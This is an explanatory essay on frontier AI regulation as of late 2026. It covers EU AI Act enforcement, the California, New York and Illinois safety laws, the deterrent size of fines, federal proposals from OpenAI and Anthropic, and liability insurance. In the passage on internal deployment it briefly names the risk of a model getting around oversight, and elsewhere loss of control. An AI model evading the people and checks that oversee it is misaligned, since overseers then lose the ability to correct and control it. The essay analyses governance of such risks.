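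The EU requires developers of models with systemic risk to test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Commission can therefore object that a safeguard is too weak even if the company did what it had promised.

The Commission's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes how to meet these duties. Its safety and security chapter calls for a framework, a report on each model and, in many cases, outside evaluation. It also sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, for a first report on a serious incident. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but a company that does not sign must still obey the Act and show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

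Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and test a model itself, if necessary with access to the source code. It can then ask the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability in the EU, or withdraw it from the market, and it can fine a developer that ignores such a request. If a developer offers its own remedy during talks, the Commission can make that promise binding. Models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

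There is no public sign that the Commission or California's attorney general had fined a developer under these rules by the start of December 2026. The RAISE Act and the main duties of SB 315 had not yet taken effect. A lack of fines could mean that companies are complying or that regulators have not looked closely. Outsiders can't tell which, because most of the reports are confidential.

### What a fine would mean to a large developer

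Take a developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue, or about $95,000 a minute.

| Law | Largest fine for a first violation | Share of yearly revenue | Time needed to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million | 0.002% | 11 minutes |
| New York | $1 million | 0.002% | 11 minutes |
| Illinois | $1 million | 0.002% | 11 minutes |
| European Union | $1.5 billion | 3% | 11 days |

Each violation after the first can cost up to $3 million in New York and Illinois, or about half an hour's revenue. Ten violations could bring fines of up to $10 million in California and $28 million in each of the other two states. None of the state laws defines how to count violations, for instance when a company omits the same test for five models.

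A $1 million fine can be enough to make a developer publish a document, because writing one costs less and the developer gains little by refusing. But it is much too small to enforce an expensive delay. Suppose Birch has this revenue and its framework requires another three months of testing, but it can earn an extra $500 million by releasing the model now. Even if all three states fined it the maximum for a first violation, Birch would still gain $497 million. If the early release also broke EU law, a possible fine of $1.5 billion would outweigh the gain if Birch thought its chance of paying was more than one in three.

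Companies have reasons to obey besides the fines. A court ruling that a developer broke a safety law would hurt its reputation, and people who suffered harm might use the ruling in their own lawsuits. New York and Illinois do not let private citizens sue for a breach of these acts, but both leave other legal rights intact. The state fines alone are too low to change the payoffs in the two-company example much.

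### What no law yet requires

None of these laws limits how fast a developer may improve its models, though the developer must carry out its duties for each new one. The sponsors of the three state laws seem to regard the lack of a limit as a serious gap. In their joint statement of September 2026, Bores and colleagues called coordinated pacing "likely the only mechanisms capable of preventing such a catastrophe".

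The state laws cover internal deployment mainly through planning and reporting. A large developer must explain in its framework how it manages the risks of using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must also send the state a summary of its assessments of these risks, normally every three months. California lets the developer choose a different reasonable schedule, while New York requires the regulator to agree to one. A developer can start using a new model internally before the next summary is due, without a regulator's approval. EU law is less clear on internal deployment because its duties mostly depend on a developer placing a model on the market.

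No American state can block a release because a model is dangerous. New York and Illinois prohibit large developers from operating without a current disclosure statement, but the statement covers ownership and contact details, and the fine for not filing one is $1,000 a day. The European Commission is the only one of these regulators that can restrict or withdraw a model in its jurisdiction. But developers do not need its approval before release, so it may not act until people are already using the model, which could be too late if the model is open-weight.

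### The federal order and two proposals

In early June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. According to Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, the order relies on voluntary review of models before release. A developer can decline the review without breaking the law. OpenAI and Anthropic each proposed a stricter federal law that month.

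OpenAI wants Congress to turn the common parts of the state laws into national law and override the states. Under its proposal, CAISI, the government body that tests AI models, would have to evaluate frontier models before release, and large developers would need yearly audits. But CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead.

Khan points out that the plan would therefore depend on how many models CAISI could test in time. If five developers each released four models a year and CAISI had the staff to evaluate 12, the other eight would go on sale before CAISI had finished testing them. Even after a completed test, the company would still decide whether to release the model, though ignoring a bad result would be more embarrassing.

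Khan's strongest criticism is that Congress could override the state laws immediately, while CAISI would need years to develop some of the tests, since there is no agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement. In the meantime, developers would have neither the state rules nor a working replacement. Congress could avoid this gap by keeping the state laws in force until the federal system was ready. SB 315 already has a less drastic solution, letting a developer comply by meeting a federal standard if Illinois judges that standard's requirements for audits and incident reports to be at least substantially equivalent to its own.

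Anthropic's proposal, published about a week after OpenAI's, would give the government a power that OpenAI's left out: to block any model that posed an unacceptable risk in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control or automated research. Amodei compares this to the Federal Aviation Administration's power to ground unsafe aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test every model above a certain amount of computing power for these risks. They could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government licenses and inspects.

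Private testers might be quicker to set up, but they could compete for customers by being lenient, so the government would have to inspect them strictly. A government with the power to block releases might also be tempted to use it to punish a company it dislikes. Amodei wants safeguards against political favouritism. Limiting the power to four named dangers would help, because officials could not then block a model merely for its political opinions.

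Neither proposal had become law by the start of December. By then, Amodei had added rules on the speed of development to his list of principles.

### Small developers

The state laws place most duties on companies with revenue above $500 million. This largely answers the usual objection to such laws, that small companies can't afford the lawyers and auditors that large ones can. A start-up that builds an app on someone else's model is not a frontier developer, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). New York also exempts academic research at its accredited universities.

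The objection is more convincing for a company about to reach the frontier, because audits and tests would be what Khan calls a tollbooth. A public fund could pay for a new developer's first tests. Exempting the developer altogether would be a mistake if its model were as dangerous as those of the leading companies, because the public would face the same risk. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may eventually need further legislation.

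### Rules that age quickly

Amodei argues that early rules can fail because regulators often lack the information to make good decisions about a complicated industry. They also face the Collingridge dilemma: a technology's effects are hard to foresee at first and hard to control by the time they are clear. In 2023 and 2024, he feared that a detailed law would create pointless paperwork and miss the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws first, expecting the information disclosed to help legislators write more precise rules later.

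This approach lets a company update its tests without waiting for a new law. The fixed threshold of 10²⁶ operations will work less well over time. If researchers learn to build an equally dangerous model with a fifth of the computing power, a developer could stay below the threshold and avoid the main duties. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year from 2027, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. The European Commission can act faster because it can adjust the EU's threshold and place a particular model under the stricter duties even if its training fell below that threshold.

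Khan warns that a regulator free to revise its standards is always open to influence from the companies that know most about the technology. Public consultation and written reasons for each change would reduce that risk but would also slow the regulator down.

### Foreign rivals and opposition in Washington

These laws apply wherever a company has its headquarters, which reduces the risk that they handicap companies that obey them against foreign competitors that don't. New York's applies to any frontier model that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state, and the EU's applies to any developer that sells there. A Chinese company that was large enough and wanted customers in those places would have the same duties as an American one.

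Enforcement would be harder against a foreign company that had no staff or property in the state, or that only published its weights for others to run. This is a weakness, but the present duties cost so little compared with training a frontier model that they are unlikely to decide who wins a technological race. The objection that regulation helps foreign competitors is much stronger against a law that forced domestic companies to wait for months.

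The Trump administration strongly opposes state laws on AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Colorado passed a law against discrimination by AI systems in 2024 but repealed it before it took effect, after political pressure and a lawsuit by xAI that the federal government joined, according to the law firm Akerman. When Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, he said Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but had been unwilling to, Capitol News Illinois reported. A federal law could replace all three state laws, and SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law overrides it. Developers therefore have some reason to treat the state duties as temporary.

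### Insurance

None of the four laws requires developers to carry liability insurance for harm their models may cause. If one did, insurers would become a second set of inspectors. American nuclear plants already have to carry such insurance.

Suppose an insurer thinks a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing $2 billion in damage. The cover costs the insurer $20 million a year on average, so it will charge at least that much. A developer that halves the risk could save about $10 million a year, and the insurer has its own money at stake when it checks whether the risk has fallen. If the law prohibited developers from operating without cover, an insurer could stop a developer by refusing to cover it, even if no regulator had the power to do so.

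Insurance works less well for the largest disasters. If a policy pays at most $2 billion, a 0.1% yearly chance of a $100 billion catastrophe costs the insurer an average of $2 million a year, so the premium would reflect only a fiftieth of the $100 million in expected yearly damage. Insurers also have little past experience to estimate such risks from, and a flaw that several developers' models share could bring claims against all of them at once. Congress would also have to settle when a developer is liable, because an insurer pays only for harm that its customer would otherwise have to pay for. OpenAI's blueprint supports liability for severe harms without a blanket exemption, but leaves the legal standard to Congress.
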